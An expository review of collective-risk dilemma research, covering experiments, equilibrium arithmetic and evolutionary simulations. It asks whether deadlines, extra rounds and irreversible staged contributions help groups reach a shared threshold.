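# Do deadlines and staged commitments change cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas?

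## The game: a shared target, a last round and a risk of losing everything

In a collective-risk dilemma, the members of a group must together pay in a fixed total by the last round of a game, or each of them risks losing whatever they have left. Researchers in economics, psychology and biology use the game as a small model of problems such as climate change, where many parties would each have to pay to avert a loss that threatens them all. Does how often groups succeed depend on whether the timetable is long or short, whether its end date is firm or vague, and whether the task is divided into stages?

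The effect of multiple rounds on cooperation is disputed because they let players test one another with small sums before staking large ones, but also let each player hold back to see who else will pay. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012) found in computer simulations that successful players left their contributions to the later rounds. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2018), however, groups of real people paid early and reached the target every time.

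### The 2008 experiment

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game. Players were in groups of six, and each started with 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, every player chose to pay 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account, then saw what each of the others had paid. If the account held at least 120 euros at the end, all six players kept the money they had not paid in, and the experimenters spent the account on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it held less, the players lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the group. They knew this probability from the start. Nobody got contributions back in either case, and a euro counted equally toward the target in every round.

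The target (or threshold) is 120 euros, half of the 240 euros that the six players hold between them. The fair share is 20 euros each, or an average of 12 euros a round from the whole group. Each player can pay up to 4 euros a round, for a group maximum of 24 euros, so a group that has paid nothing by the end of round five can still reach exactly 120 euros if everyone pays the maximum in each of the five remaining rounds.

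With a 90 percent risk of loss, five of ten groups reached the target. With a 50 percent risk one group in ten did, and with a 10 percent risk none did. The groups that failed at the highest risk fell only a little short, which left contributors worse off than players who gave nothing. A player who has given 18 euros to such a group still holds 22 and has a one-in-ten chance of keeping them, for an expected 2.20 euros, compared with 4 euros for a player who gave nothing.

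Contributions came late. According to Vicens and colleagues, the 2008 groups stayed below the pace of 12 euros a round until the end of the game, and those that reached the target did so by paying more in the last rounds. In *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013) describe the same shift towards the second half in the high-risk groups. They note that it fits both a wish to live off the others' payments and a fear of paying into an account that will fall short anyway.

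### When paying is an equilibrium

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Whether paying can be an equilibrium depends on the risk of loss.

Take a group that is going to meet the target exactly, and one player in it who gives a total of c out of an endowment E. That player goes home with E − c for certain. Now suppose that this player alone decides to give less. The group misses the target, and whatever the player still gives is wasted, so the best way to cut back is to give nothing at all. The player then holds the whole of E but keeps it only with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of loss. On average this is worth (1 − p)E. Cutting back brings no gain so long as

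E − c ≥ (1 − p)E, which simplifies to c ≤ pE.

A player should be willing to give any amount up to the expected loss from failure. Giving more than c is also pointless, because c is enough to meet the target. With the numbers from the 2008 experiment, the condition works out as follows.

| Risk of loss | Fair share paid, target met | Nothing paid, target missed (average) | Most a player should give (pE) | Groups that succeeded in 2008 |
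|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 euros | 4 euros | 36 euros | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 20 euros | 20 euros | 20 euros | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 20 euros | 36 euros | 4 euros | 0 of 10 |

At a 90 percent risk, the limit is well above the fair share. At 50 percent the two are equal, so paying nothing in a group that fails and paying half in a group that succeeds earn the same on average, and a player who thinks only of average earnings has no reason to prefer either. For this reason, Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023) chose a 50 percent risk for their four-player version of the game in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*. But paying half in a group that succeeds leaves 20 euros for certain, while paying nothing in a group that fails leaves an even chance of 40 euros or nothing, so a cautious player ought to lean towards paying. Nine groups in ten still failed at this risk level, which suggests that many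 players doubted the rest of the group or hoped that the others would pay for them.

At a 10 percent risk, no player should give more than 4 euros. Six such players would raise only 24 euros, so no division of the 120-euro target can be an equilibrium. Players do better, individually and as a group, if they keep their money and take the chance. People in the 10 percent groups still contributed considerable sums. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that players may dislike losses more than they value gains of the same size, or may infer from how the experimenters present the game that they ought to reach the target. Either way, expected earnings do not fully explain how people play this game, so predictions about timing based on earnings alone need some caution.

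The condition also shows how the game differs from an ordinary public-goods game, in which every contribution benefits the group a little by itself and a selfish player does best to give nothing whatever the others do. Here, if the other five have given 100 euros, the sixth player is pivotal, meaning that their contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold. With equal shares, both the group and each pivotal player gain from paying when the risk is above 50 percent. So in a group at 90 percent risk that expects everyone to pay 20 euros, no player gains by giving less.

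If the other five players give nothing, the sixth cannot reach 120 euros with 40, so anything they pay is wasted. Nobody paying is therefore also an equilibrium, even at a 90 percent risk, although it leaves each player with 4 euros on average instead of the 20 they would keep by splitting the target equally. Many unequal divisions are equilibria too. For example, four players might give 30 euros each and two might give nothing. The four then keep 10 euros each, more than the 4 they could expect by backing out, and the two keep all 40. When contributions come in steps of 2 euros, there are about 1.2 million ways to divide 120 euros among six players so that nobody gives more than 36, and each is an equilibrium at a 90 percent risk. At a 50 percent risk, only the equal one of these divisions is still an equilibrium. This count excludes the many ways players could spread the same totals over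 ten rounds.

The players' problem is therefore largely one of coordination. They need some confidence that the others will pay, and they need to settle on who pays how much, though each would prefer that the others pay more. An equal split is the obvious candidate, since Vicens and colleagues note that if all players must behave alike, the only two equilibria are everyone giving nothing and everyone giving 20 euros. But the players cannot talk, so they can only go by what the others put into the account. Malthouse and colleagues cite a large body of research in which a significant proportion of people respond to such information as conditional cooperators, who contribute while others contribute and stop when others stop.

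### Reasoning backwards and learning by copying

Equilibrium analysis identifies outcomes that could last, but when the risk is high there are too many for it to be much use as a forecast. Theorists have two main ways of narrowing them down, which rest on very different assumptions about the players.

Backward induction means solving a game by working out the last move first and reasoning back to the start. Suppose one round is left and the account holds 116 euros. Five players have given 20 euros each and will give no more. The sixth has given 16 and holds 24. If this player pays the missing 4 euros, they keep 20 for certain. If they refuse, they risk losing all 24 and keep an average of 2.40 euros at a 90 percent risk, 12 at 50 percent and 21.60 at 10 percent. The player therefore pays at 90 and 50 percent and refuses at 10 percent. Money already paid no longer affects the choice, so at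 a 50 percent risk the last 4 euros are clearly worth paying, although the full 20 were only just worth it at the start. Players who foresee this can then work out what to do in round nine, in round eight, and so on. Hilbe and colleagues find that fully rational players who intend to reach the target pay nothing in the first half of the game and the maximum in the second.

The method requires each player to reason correctly through all ten rounds and to trust the other five to do the same. An evolutionary model drops both requirements. It starts with a population of players who follow different fixed strategies, and strategies that earn more are copied more often. In the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues, a strategy has one rule for each round, which sets how much to pay depending on whether the common account has reached a certain level. Players in each generation play several games before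 their strategies are copied, and copies occasionally change at random.

In a simple evolutionary model, two players play a single round, and the target equals one player's endowment, so the fair share is half. The model leaves out the few players who would give everything, so the population consists of fair-sharers, who give half, and defectors, who give nothing. If p is the risk of losing everything when the target is missed, a defector expects to keep a fraction 1 − p of the endowment with any partner. A fair-sharer keeps half for certain with another fair-sharer, but expects only (1 − p)/2 with a defector. The two types earn the same when the proportion of fair-sharers is (1 − p)/p. Above that proportion, fair-sharers earn more and spread until everyone contributes; below it, they die out. With a 90 percent risk, the tipping point is about 11 percent of the population. With a 50 percent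 risk, it is the whole population, so a single defector is enough to put fair-sharers at a disadvantage.

Cooperation is much harder to establish in a group of six at the same 90 percent risk. A fair-sharer needs all five partners to be fair-sharers too, which happens with probability x to the fifth power. This reaches the required one in nine only when about 64 percent of the population are fair-sharers. Similarly, in simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, groups of twelve typically failed at a risk where pairs almost always reached the target. Both calculations assume a single round, in which players contribute without knowing what the others will contribute. One version of the question about timing is whether further rounds lower the tipping point.

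These evolutionary models show how behaviour might change with experience, because their strategies develop over many games. The participants in the 2008 experiment played only once, so its results show how newcomers behave.

### The same game with other players

Later researchers have repeated the ten-round game with a 90 percent risk of losing everything and a known end date, and success rates have varied widely.

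Vicens and colleagues ran the game at a public fair in Barcelona in December 2015. Participants across the whole experiment were aged 11 to 73. They played on tablets and took about eight seconds over each round. The money was to pay for tree planting. All 24 groups with equal endowments reached the target. They were ahead of the pace of 12 euros a round from the start and stopped paying once they had reached the target, which was the opposite of the 2008 groups' pattern.

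In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) ran the game without the climate story in Brussels, mostly with students. Eight of twelve groups succeeded. Their payments kept close to the minimum pace, and they reached the target only in the last round. Only ten of the 48 people in these groups paid a steady 2 units a round. Players seem to have judged fairness by the total paid over the whole game, and not to have minded much when the money arrived.

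Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025) tested a more recent version with students and other residents in Bonn at the end of 2024, in *Cooperative climate action under background risk*. They replaced the 90 percent chance of losing everything with a certain loss of 90 percent of the remaining money, which keeps the average loss the same but removes the gamble. Fifteen of the 17 comparison groups, which played without any further risk, succeeded.

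| Experiment | Groups that reached the target | Course of payments |
|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues | 5 of 10 | Behind the pace, then a late rise |
| Vicens and colleagues, equal endowments | 24 of 24 | Ahead of the pace, then a stop |
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues, fixed end date | 8 of 12 | Close to the pace, target met in the last round |
| Luo and colleagues, comparison groups | 15 of 17 | Fairly even |

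Chance could explain some of these differences, since eight successes in twelve groups in Brussels is not statistically distinguishable from five in ten in 2008. But it is unlikely to explain the gap between the 2008 groups and those at the Barcelona fair, where all 24 succeeded. If all 34 groups had been equally likely to fail, the five failures would all have fallen among the ten 2008 groups only about once in 1,100 times by chance. The studies recruited different people, put the money towards different causes and displayed different things on screen, and their results don't show which difference mattered. Groups can succeed without the climate story, though, as eight of the twelve in Brussels did.

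Four experiments with the same number of rounds and the same firm deadline produced success rates from 50 to 100 percent. Comparing a ten-round game in one laboratory with a staged game in another therefore reveals very little about the effect of timing, and the useful evidence has to come from experiments that change only the timetable. High success rates are also a problem, because no deadline or milestone can improve the result where every group already succeeds. Luo and colleagues describe a loss of this size as a relatively favourable setting in which groups commonly succeed.

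Failures at high risk tend to be near misses. The unsuccessful groups of 2008 fell marginally short, those in Brussels were always very close to the target, and the two in Bonn were each within 4 tokens of 120. These groups contributed nearly all of the target but failed to settle who would supply the last few units, a failure that a different timetable might plausibly prevent or cause.

### Four things that timing can mean

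Writers use "time" and "timing" for several features of the game that can vary separately, and a finding about one may not hold for another.

Hilbe and colleagues vary the number of rounds in their simulations and set the maximum contribution per round so that a player who pays it every time exactly uses up the endowment. With 40 euros, a player can pay at most 4 euros a round over ten rounds and at most 2 over twenty. A longer game therefore gives players more chances to observe one another and also makes each step smaller. Calendar time matters little, because in the model a single decision becomes a game with many rounds when players can see what others are doing along the way. Neighbours who pile up sandbags against a flood may finish in one night, but they are still playing such a game if each can see throughout whether the others are working.

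In the 2008 game, everybody knows that the deadline, the last round in which contributions count, is round ten. Fernández Domingos and colleagues compared this with two versions in which the deadline was uncertain. In one, the game lasted at least eight rounds, and a die throw after the eighth and each later round ended it with probability one-third. In the other, it lasted at least six rounds and ended with probability one-fifth after the sixth and each later round. Both versions last ten rounds on average, so they change what players know about the deadline but not the game's expected length.

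A timetable may also contain interim targets, or milestones, which are smaller totals that the group must reach before the deadline. There may be a penalty for missing one. Milestones can leave the number of rounds and the end date unchanged, but they let the group see partway through whether it is on course. Milinski and two co-authors tried milestones in 2011 with groups of rich and poor players.

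In the standard game, contributions are irreversible, meaning that players cannot take them back. A player who pays 4 euros in the first round loses that money even if the others pay nothing, so paying early is risky. It is also a believable signal for the same reason, because the money stays in the account whatever happens next. If players could withdraw contributions, paying early would be less risky, but the others would learn less from it, and a group that had 120 euros in round nine could end round ten with less.

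## The case for many small steps

The main argument for dividing a costly task into stages predates the collective-risk game. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) considers two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Nobody can enforce the agreement. If one side pays first, the other is tempted to keep its money, and because both can foresee this, neither pays. Schelling proposes splitting the million into a series of small contributions, so that "each can try the other's good faith for a small price". If each side pays in a hundred instalments of 10,000 dollars, a party that stops as soon as the other does loses at most 10,000 dollars.

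Splitting the sum also discourages early cheating, because a party that skips an early instalment loses whatever it hoped to gain from the other side's remaining ones. Two parties who will never deal with each other again therefore have some of the incentives of long-standing partners. Schelling adds that small bargains are good practice for large ones. They let each side show that it understands the need for trust, and a record of successful deals makes it easier to propose the next one without looking overeager.

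Neither side has much reason to pay the last instalment, because nothing follows it. If both foresee this, they have little reason to pay the instalment before it either, and by backward induction the same is true of every earlier one. This problem is less serious in the collective-risk game, so Schelling's argument fits the game better than it fits his own example. The last payment in the game can decide whether the group reaches the threshold, so a player who withholds it puts their own remaining money at risk.

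### What a trial payment costs

The 2008 experiment shows how small the "small price" can be. If a player facing a 90 percent risk expects the group to fail unless somebody starts contributing, paying nothing leaves that player with 4 euros on average.

Suppose there is only one round, so the player must contribute the full fair share of 20 euros without knowing what the others will do. If the group succeeds, the player keeps 20 euros. If it fails, the player has a one-in-ten chance of keeping 20 euros, worth 2 euros on average. Contributing is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least 11 percent.

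With ten rounds, the player can contribute 2 euros as a trial and stop if nobody follows. If the group then fails, the player has a one-in-ten chance of keeping 38 euros, worth 3.80 on average. The trial costs only 20 cents on average, because the player would probably have lost the 2 euros anyway. It is worthwhile if it has just over a 1 percent chance of leading the group to the target. The gap is wider when the risk of loss is 60 percent. The player then needs a 67 percent chance of success to justify paying 20 euros at once, but only a 17 percent chance to justify a 2-euro trial.

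These figures assume that the first round reveals what the others will do in the remaining nine. Here Schelling's argument fits the game less well than it fits the Red Cross example, where every instalment does some good even if the series breaks off. In a collective-risk dilemma, money that falls short of the threshold averts nothing, so a player who has paid 2 euros a round in a group that stalls after round eight has wasted 16 euros, not 2. Because the possible loss grows with each round, small steps protect the players only if groups that start well tend to finish.

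### Why finishing gets easier

There is good reason to expect small steps to help cooperation. Contributions are irreversible, so players should treat what they have already paid as a sunk cost. Hilbe and colleagues' condition for the whole game, c ≤ pE, then applies afresh to the rest of the game. A player who has R left and must still pay x for the group to reach the target should do so if x ≤ pR, provided that the others pay their part. Each payment reduces x and R by the same amount, but x falls faster in proportion, so the risk needed to justify finishing drops. For a player giving a fair share of 20 euros out of 40, it falls as follows.

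| Already paid | Still to pay (x) | Money left (R) | Lowest risk at which finishing is worthwhile (x/R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 euros | 20 euros | 40 euros | 1/2 |
| 10 euros | 10 euros | 30 euros | 1/3 |
| 16 euros | 4 euros | 24 euros | 1/6 |
| 18 euros | 2 euros | 22 euros | 1/11 |

A group at 10 percent risk has no reason to aim for the target at the outset. But if its members had already paid 18 euros each, they would do well to finish, since the last 2 euros are slightly less than the expected loss of 2.20. At higher risks, the table shows why earlier payments make it easier to trust the others. When the risk is 60 percent, a player at the start may reasonably doubt that the others think the fair share is worth paying. Once everyone has paid 10 euros, stopping would clearly be a mistake for any of them, and each player can see that this is true for the others too.

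But the same arithmetic makes early payers easy to exploit. At 90 percent risk, a player who has already given the full 20 euros still has 20 left to protect, and would contribute as much as 18 more rather than let the group fail. The other players can see this and may leave the shortfall to those who paid first. Sunk payments make a group that is well on its way more likely to finish, but they don't ensure that players share the burden evenly. A player who fears ending up with too much of it has a reason not to start.

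### What a second round adds

Hilbe and colleagues let strategies compete in a population, first with one round and then with two, because it is hard to tell from a single player's reasoning whether the benefits of testing outweigh the temptation to hold back.

The one-round game is the two-player model described earlier, in which fair-sharers spread only if they make up more than (1 − p)/p of the population. Defectors must therefore make up less than 1 − (1 − p)/p, or (2p − 1)/p. This limit is one-third at a 60 percent risk and eight-ninths at a 90 percent risk.

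The simulations also include altruists, who pay their whole endowment. They die out, but first they give defectors an advantage, because a defector who meets an altruist keeps everything, while a fair-sharer keeps only half. This is why roughly a quarter of random starting populations end in universal defection at a 90 percent risk, whereas the formula alone would give about one in nine.

In the two-round game, each player has an endowment of 1, and the pair must again contribute a total of 1. Each player can contribute 0 or 1/2 in each round, and sees the partner's first contribution before choosing the second. A strategy therefore specifies a first contribution and a response to each of the partner's two possible first contributions, so there are eight possible strategies.

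| First round | Second round, if the partner paid | Second round, if the partner did not | Type of player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Defector |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | Wait-and-see player |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | Conditional cooperator |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Late fair-sharer |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | Early fair-sharer |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | Pays again to make up for a partner who held back |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Pays again only if the partner paid |
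| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Altruist |

The wait-and-see player hopes the partner will contribute both shares, and contributes only if the partner has not started. Two such players reach the target in the second round. But a wait-and-see player adds nothing when paired with someone who contributes a fair share early, so the pair misses the target.

The conditional cooperator is the more important addition. When nobody goes first, this player contributes nothing and earns exactly what a defector earns, so they lose nothing by being ready to cooperate. When the partner is an early fair-sharer, the conditional cooperator completes the target and keeps 1/2, while a defector would expect only 1 − p. Two conditional cooperators will wait for each other and miss the target, but conditional cooperators make it much safer for somebody else to start.

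For example, in a population at 80 percent risk with 10 percent fair-sharers and 90 percent defectors, fair sharing dies out because the defectors exceed the limit of 75 percent. A fair-sharer earns 0.14 on average and a defector 0.20. The outcome changes if there is a second round, the fair-sharers pay in the first, and the other 90 percent consists of 70 percent defectors and 20 percent conditional cooperators. The fair-sharers then earn 0.22 and the conditional cooperators 0.23, while the defectors still earn 0.20. Both cooperative types spread and the defectors decline, although the number of people willing to go first has not changed.

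Hilbe and colleagues ran the two-round game from 20,000 random starting populations. At an 80 percent risk, more than 95 percent of them learned to reach the target, compared with 63 percent in the one-round game. The extra round also raised the lowest average payoff, which occurs at an intermediate risk, by more than 17 percent. Below a 50 percent risk, the extra round made no difference.

Part of the improvement may come from the starting populations. The one-round game has three strategies and the two-round game has eight. If the simulations draw their starting populations evenly from the available strategies, defectors make up on average a third of the population in the one-round game and an eighth in the two-round game. That smaller share could make cooperation more likely in the two-round game even if responding to a partner had no benefit.

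### Larger groups and longer games

This objection applies less to the simulations with more players, because random changes keep introducing new strategies over many generations. The population was 100, and the target was half of each group's combined endowment. With six rounds and an 80 percent risk, players in groups of twelve earned about a fifth of their endowment, while those in pairs earned close to half.

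More rounds narrowed this gap. In groups of six, adding rounds raised the chance of reaching the target whenever the risk was above 50 percent, and the gain was especially large at intermediate risks such as 80 percent. Help is also most useful at these intermediate risks, because many groups succeed without it when the risk is very high, and nothing makes contributing worthwhile when the risk is low. But some groups of six failed even with twelve rounds and a risk close to 100 percent.

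The early rounds still mattered in these simulations, even though players came to make much of their contribution late. A few early contributions can prompt conditional cooperators to contribute and move a population out of general defection. Players then learn to wait, because those who contribute late are harder to exploit. Hilbe and colleagues therefore describe early contributions as a catalyst.

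They also point to a parallel in the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which one person's effort is enough to benefit everybody. Weesie found in 1993 that people are more likely to volunteer when they can wait to see whether somebody else will, and that when their costs differ, the person with the lowest cost volunteers immediately. Time helps the players in that game settle on a single volunteer. Coordination is harder in the collective-risk game, because several players must contribute and each cares how much the others give.

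### Why completion needs to pay

In the game behind the evolutionary results, sharing the cost was already an equilibrium with a single round, at least above a 50 percent risk. More rounds made players more likely to reach that equilibrium. In a separate line of economic theory, stages can also make cooperation possible where no single-round equilibrium would support it.

Marx and Matthews (2000), in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, study a group that pays for a project over several periods. Players know one another's costs and benefits, may give any amount in any period, and see only the group's total. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, describe the model as one where each player's benefit rises in proportion to the total contributed, and completing the project may bring an extra benefit, the payoff jump. A euro from one player returns less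 than a euro to that player but more than a euro to the group, so each would prefer the others to pay.

A small example shows how stages can help. Two players face a project that costs 9.50 euros. Every euro in the account is worth 60 cents to each of them, so a player who pays in a euro loses 40 cents. Each player receives a 40-cent bonus when the project is complete. In a single round, a player who pays half the cost loses 1.90 euros to gain a 40-cent bonus, so neither will do it.

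With three rounds, each player pays 2.25 euros, then 1.50, then 1, and both stop paying for good if either misses a payment.

- In the last round, paying 1 euro costs a player 40 cents net and secures the 40-cent bonus, so it is just worth doing.
- In the second round, paying 1.50 costs 60 cents net. Refusing would end the project, and the last round is worth 60 cents to each player: the 40-cent bonus plus a net gain of 20 cents when both pay.
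- In the first round, paying 2.25 costs 90 cents net, and the two remaining rounds are together worth 90 cents.

The bonus is far too small to pay for the whole project, but it is large enough to make the last payment worthwhile, and the prospect of each payment makes a larger one worthwhile in the round before it. Without the bonus, the last euro is not worth paying, so nobody pays in the last round. Nobody then has a reason to pay in the second round, and the scheme unravels. Lockwood and Thomas note that a project with no bonus can avoid this only if there is no known last period.

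Marx and Matthews find that players can essentially complete the project in equilibrium if the horizon is long, their preferences are similar, and either they are patient or the periods are short. In some of these equilibria the project takes hardly any time, because the players move through many very short periods. Completion therefore depends on how many times the players can respond to one another, which agrees with Hilbe and colleagues' point that calendar time is not essential. The order of moves can also matter. Lockwood and Thomas cite earlier work by Admati and Perry in which players take turns, and nobody contributes if no player would be willing to complete the project alone.

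The collective-risk game has a large payoff jump. At a 90 percent risk, a player with 20 euros left gains nothing from the first 119 euros in the account, then gains 18 euros on average when the total reaches 120. This jump makes the final payment much easier to secure than in an ordinary public-goods game. It also makes Marx and Matthews's result less necessary, since a fair split is an equilibrium in a single round at that risk.

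The steps in the example get smaller over time. Schelling's reason for starting with a small payment instead is doubt about whether the other side can be trusted. Players in the model have no such doubt because they already know one another's preferences, so they can take the largest step first, when they have the most future cooperation to lose.

### When nobody can go back

Lockwood and Thomas study how irreversibility affects cooperation between two players who have no deadline. In each period, both players choose a level of cooperation, which they may raise but never lower. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff and raises the other's. Disarmament is one of their examples, since a country may find it hard to rebuild complex weapons after destroying them.

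Cooperation is irreversible here, so neither player need fear that the other will backtrack, but neither can punish the other by withdrawing cooperation. The only penalty left is to refuse any further increase. The two can therefore never move to full cooperation in one step, because there would be nothing left to withhold, and each would do better by staying put while the other moved.

In one of their examples, a player earns the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of their own. At full cooperation, a level of 1, each earns 1/2 per period. If both were meant to jump straight to 1, a player who stayed at 0 would earn 1 in every period from then on, and the other could do nothing about it. Suppose players value next period's earnings at 80 percent of this period's. The best path that both will follow then starts at 0.40, rises to 0.50, then to about 0.56 and 0.59, and keeps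 rising towards 0.80 without reaching it.

Cooperation stops short of the full level, 1, because near that level the players gain almost nothing when both raise their levels further, while each still saves an appreciable amount by not raising their own. The more weight the players give to the future, the closer they can get to full cooperation. This shortfall depends on benefits that diminish smoothly. If benefits stay proportional to contributions up to the full level, sufficiently patient players can approach full cooperation, while less patient ones cannot cooperate at all.

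A payoff jump at the end does not necessarily help. Lockwood and Thomas give an example in which each player benefits only from the other's contribution, and this benefit doubles from 1 to 2 when the other reaches the full level. Neither player takes the last step, because it lowers the payoff of the player who takes it and rewards only the other, who has nothing further to offer in return. Even very patient players earn an average of 0.5 per period instead of a possible 1.5. The jump in the collective-risk game works because it rewards everyone, including the player whose payment completes the target.

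Lockwood and Thomas also find that players can sustain more cooperation if they can reverse a small part of what they have done. Reversibility makes cheating more profitable, but it also makes punishment harsher, and in their model the second effect is stronger. With any degree of reversibility, sufficiently patient players can even cooperate fully from the start. This seriously qualifies the argument from sunk payments. Irreversible steps help a group approaching a shared threshold because they make the remaining task smaller. But in an open-ended relationship with no threshold, irreversibility forces the players to go slowly, and they may be better off without it.

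### Does giving in stages work for the reasons given?

Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007) ran an experiment comparing a public-goods game with one round of contributions to one with several. They tested whether people give more when they can do so in stages, as Schelling's argument suggests, and whether this depends on a payoff jump at completion, as Marx and Matthews predict.

People did give more in the game with several rounds, but the increase did not appear to depend on a payoff jump or on whether players could respond to what others in their group had given. The finding about the jump goes against the theory of Marx and Matthews, in which cooperation should unravel without a jump when the last round is known. The finding about responses is more damaging to the case for small steps as a whole, because if stages work by letting people test one another, they should make little difference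 when nobody can react.

An experiment may find no dependence because it was too small to detect one. Still, the result allows other explanations, such as people treating each round as a new request to give. If something like this happened, a longer game could raise contributions without building trust, and it might do little for a group whose members stop contributing because they doubt one another.

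The experiment also used a public goods game without a threshold that players must reach to avoid losing their money, so it does not test the effect of sunk payments in a collective-risk dilemma. The four ten-round experiments compared earlier do not test it either, because none included a single-round version. For the collective-risk game itself, the finding that more rounds help comes from simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, in which players learn over many games when an early payment is worth the risk.

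## The case that a known deadline breeds delay

In the simulations where extra rounds help groups succeed, players also spend many of those rounds waiting. In the 2008 game, a euro counts the same in round ten as in round one, so paying early has no advantage in itself, and everyone can work out the latest round in which the group can start and still reach its target. Sensible players who know the deadline may wait until that round, which would leave the group no room for mistakes.

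### What five empty rounds do

Under the 2008 rules, six players who pay nothing in the first five rounds can still raise exactly 120 euros, but only if they all pay the maximum in every remaining round.

| Opening rounds with no payments | Most the group can still raise | Missed 4-euro payments it can absorb | Most that one player can still pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 euros | 30 | 40 euros |
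| 1 | 216 euros | 24 | 36 euros |
| 2 | 192 euros | 18 | 32 euros |
| 3 | 168 euros | 12 | 28 euros |
| 4 | 144 euros | 6 | 24 euros |
| 5 | 120 euros | 0 | 20 euros |
| 6 | 96 euros | Target out of reach | 16 euros |

The last column shows why a player might want to wait. At a 90 percent risk of loss, it can make sense to pay up to 36 euros to save the group, and the other players know this. If nobody pays in the first five rounds, each player can then pay at most 20 euros, the fair share, so nobody can cover for anyone else. Hilbe and colleagues describe late payment as a self-commitment, meaning that players limit their own future choices to influence what others do. Players who hold back early cannot make up a shortfall later, so the others must either pay or face the loss.

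Waiting also settles who pays what, the main difficulty in this game. A player who can give 0, 2 or 4 euros a round has 8,953 ways to spread 20 euros over ten rounds. Only 161 ways remain after three rounds of giving nothing, 21 remain after four, and one remains after five.

But this protection leaves the group no room for missed payments. If each player has a 2 percent chance of missing each payment, through carelessness or a misunderstanding, all thirty remaining payments arrive only about 55 percent of the time. At a 90 percent risk of loss, that cuts each player's expected earnings from 20 euros to about 12. A group that had paid 12 euros a round would have contributed 60 euros by the halfway point and could still reach the target after missing fifteen payments of 4 euros.

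### Reasoning back from round ten

Backward induction shows why players who have waited this long should then pay. In round ten, each has 4 euros left to pay, and keeps 20 euros by paying or 2.40 on average by refusing at a 90 percent risk. A player who expects everyone to pay in round ten faces a similar choice in round nine, and the same reasoning extends back to round six. Continuing to pay is worth 20 euros in each of these rounds, while refusing is worth 2.80 on average in round nine and 4 in round six.

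Now suppose that one player pays 4 euros in round five. The group needs another 116 euros and can raise 120, so it can miss one of the thirty remaining payments and still succeed. Any player can save 4 euros by skipping a payment, provided that nobody else skips one. If someone other than the early payer skips, the early payer gives 24 euros in total and the player who skipped gives 16. If two players each skip a payment, the account stops at 116 euros and the group fails. The early payment was meant to help, but it gives players a reason to hold back and creates a conflict over who gets to do so.

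A player gains more by stopping payments in a group that has paid steadily. Suppose all six players have paid 2 euros a round and one stops after round five. The other five must now raise the remaining 60 euros by paying 12 each instead of 10. Each still has 30 euros and, at a 90 percent risk of losing it, would pay up to 27 to protect the rest, so they have good reason to cover the gap. The player who stopped keeps 30 euros and the others keep 18. If the same player stopped after five rounds in which nobody had paid, the group would fail, leaving that player with 4 euros on average.

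However, rational players can also contribute at a steady pace if they all expect anyone who falls behind to catch up and nobody offers to make up the shortfall. This requires a shared understanding, which is hard to reach when players cannot talk. They no longer need one after five rounds without contributions.

### Late payers in a simulated population

The argument so far assumes that players reason carefully. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, Abou Chakra and Traulsen examined whether the same pattern appears among players who do not reason at all. They simulated the ten-round game in groups of six, using the method that Hilbe and colleagues later adopted, in which a player's payment each round depends on how much is in the common account. Players following such a rule can give up when their group falls behind, or make up the shortfall.

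All players started with random strategies, and average payments and earnings settled within about 200 generations. At a 10 percent risk, payments fell to almost nothing. At the high risk level used in the 2008 experiment, players paid about half of their endowment on average, and groups reached the target in more than 80 percent of games.

At high risk, one pattern of contributions came to dominate, which the paper calls "fair rational". These players give nothing in the first half of the game and the maximum in the second half, so they contribute their full fair share as late as they can. Abou Chakra and Traulsen tested how durable this pattern was by filling a population with one type of player and measuring how long that type remained a majority. They compared these late fair-sharers with players who gave their fair share steadily or early, players who gave nothing, and players who gave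 everything. The late fair-sharers lasted longest at the highest risks, while the players who gave nothing lasted longest at lower risks.

Fair-sharers all earn the same when they meet one another, whether they pay early or late. But if a player holds back in a population of early payers, several rounds remain for the others to compensate. If some of them have strategies that make up the shortfall, the deviator profits and its strategy spreads. Among late payers there is no time left to compensate, so a deviator always loses along with everyone else.

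Abou Chakra and Traulsen also varied the maximum payment per round, which determined when players started paying. In the units of the 2008 game, players with a limit of 2 euros had to pay in every round to reach 20, and did. With a limit of 4 euros they started in round six, and with a limit of 10 they started in round nine. A limit of 20 would let everyone wait until round ten, which would turn the game back into a single round in which nobody knows what the others will do.

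So a low limit on each payment makes a group start paying sooner, even with the same deadline. Players also need to know the limit. If they believe they can each pay 5 euros a round, they can wait until round seven to start, but if the true limit is 4 euros, the group can then raise only 96 euros. Abou Chakra and Traulsen warn of this kind of misplaced optimism about catching up.

Late payment still prevailed at high risk when the risk fell smoothly as the group paid in more, instead of dropping at a sharp threshold. Delay did depend on late payments being worth as much as early ones. Once the common account earned enough interest for a small early payment to replace a larger late one, payments moved into the first half of the game, and groups could reach the target with less than half of their endowments. Early payment was a less stable pattern, though, because other strategies kept invading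 and disrupting it. According to *Evolution of conditional cooperation in collective-risk social dilemma with repeated group interactions* (2023), earlier studies also found that adding losses to the game can shift players from late to early payment.

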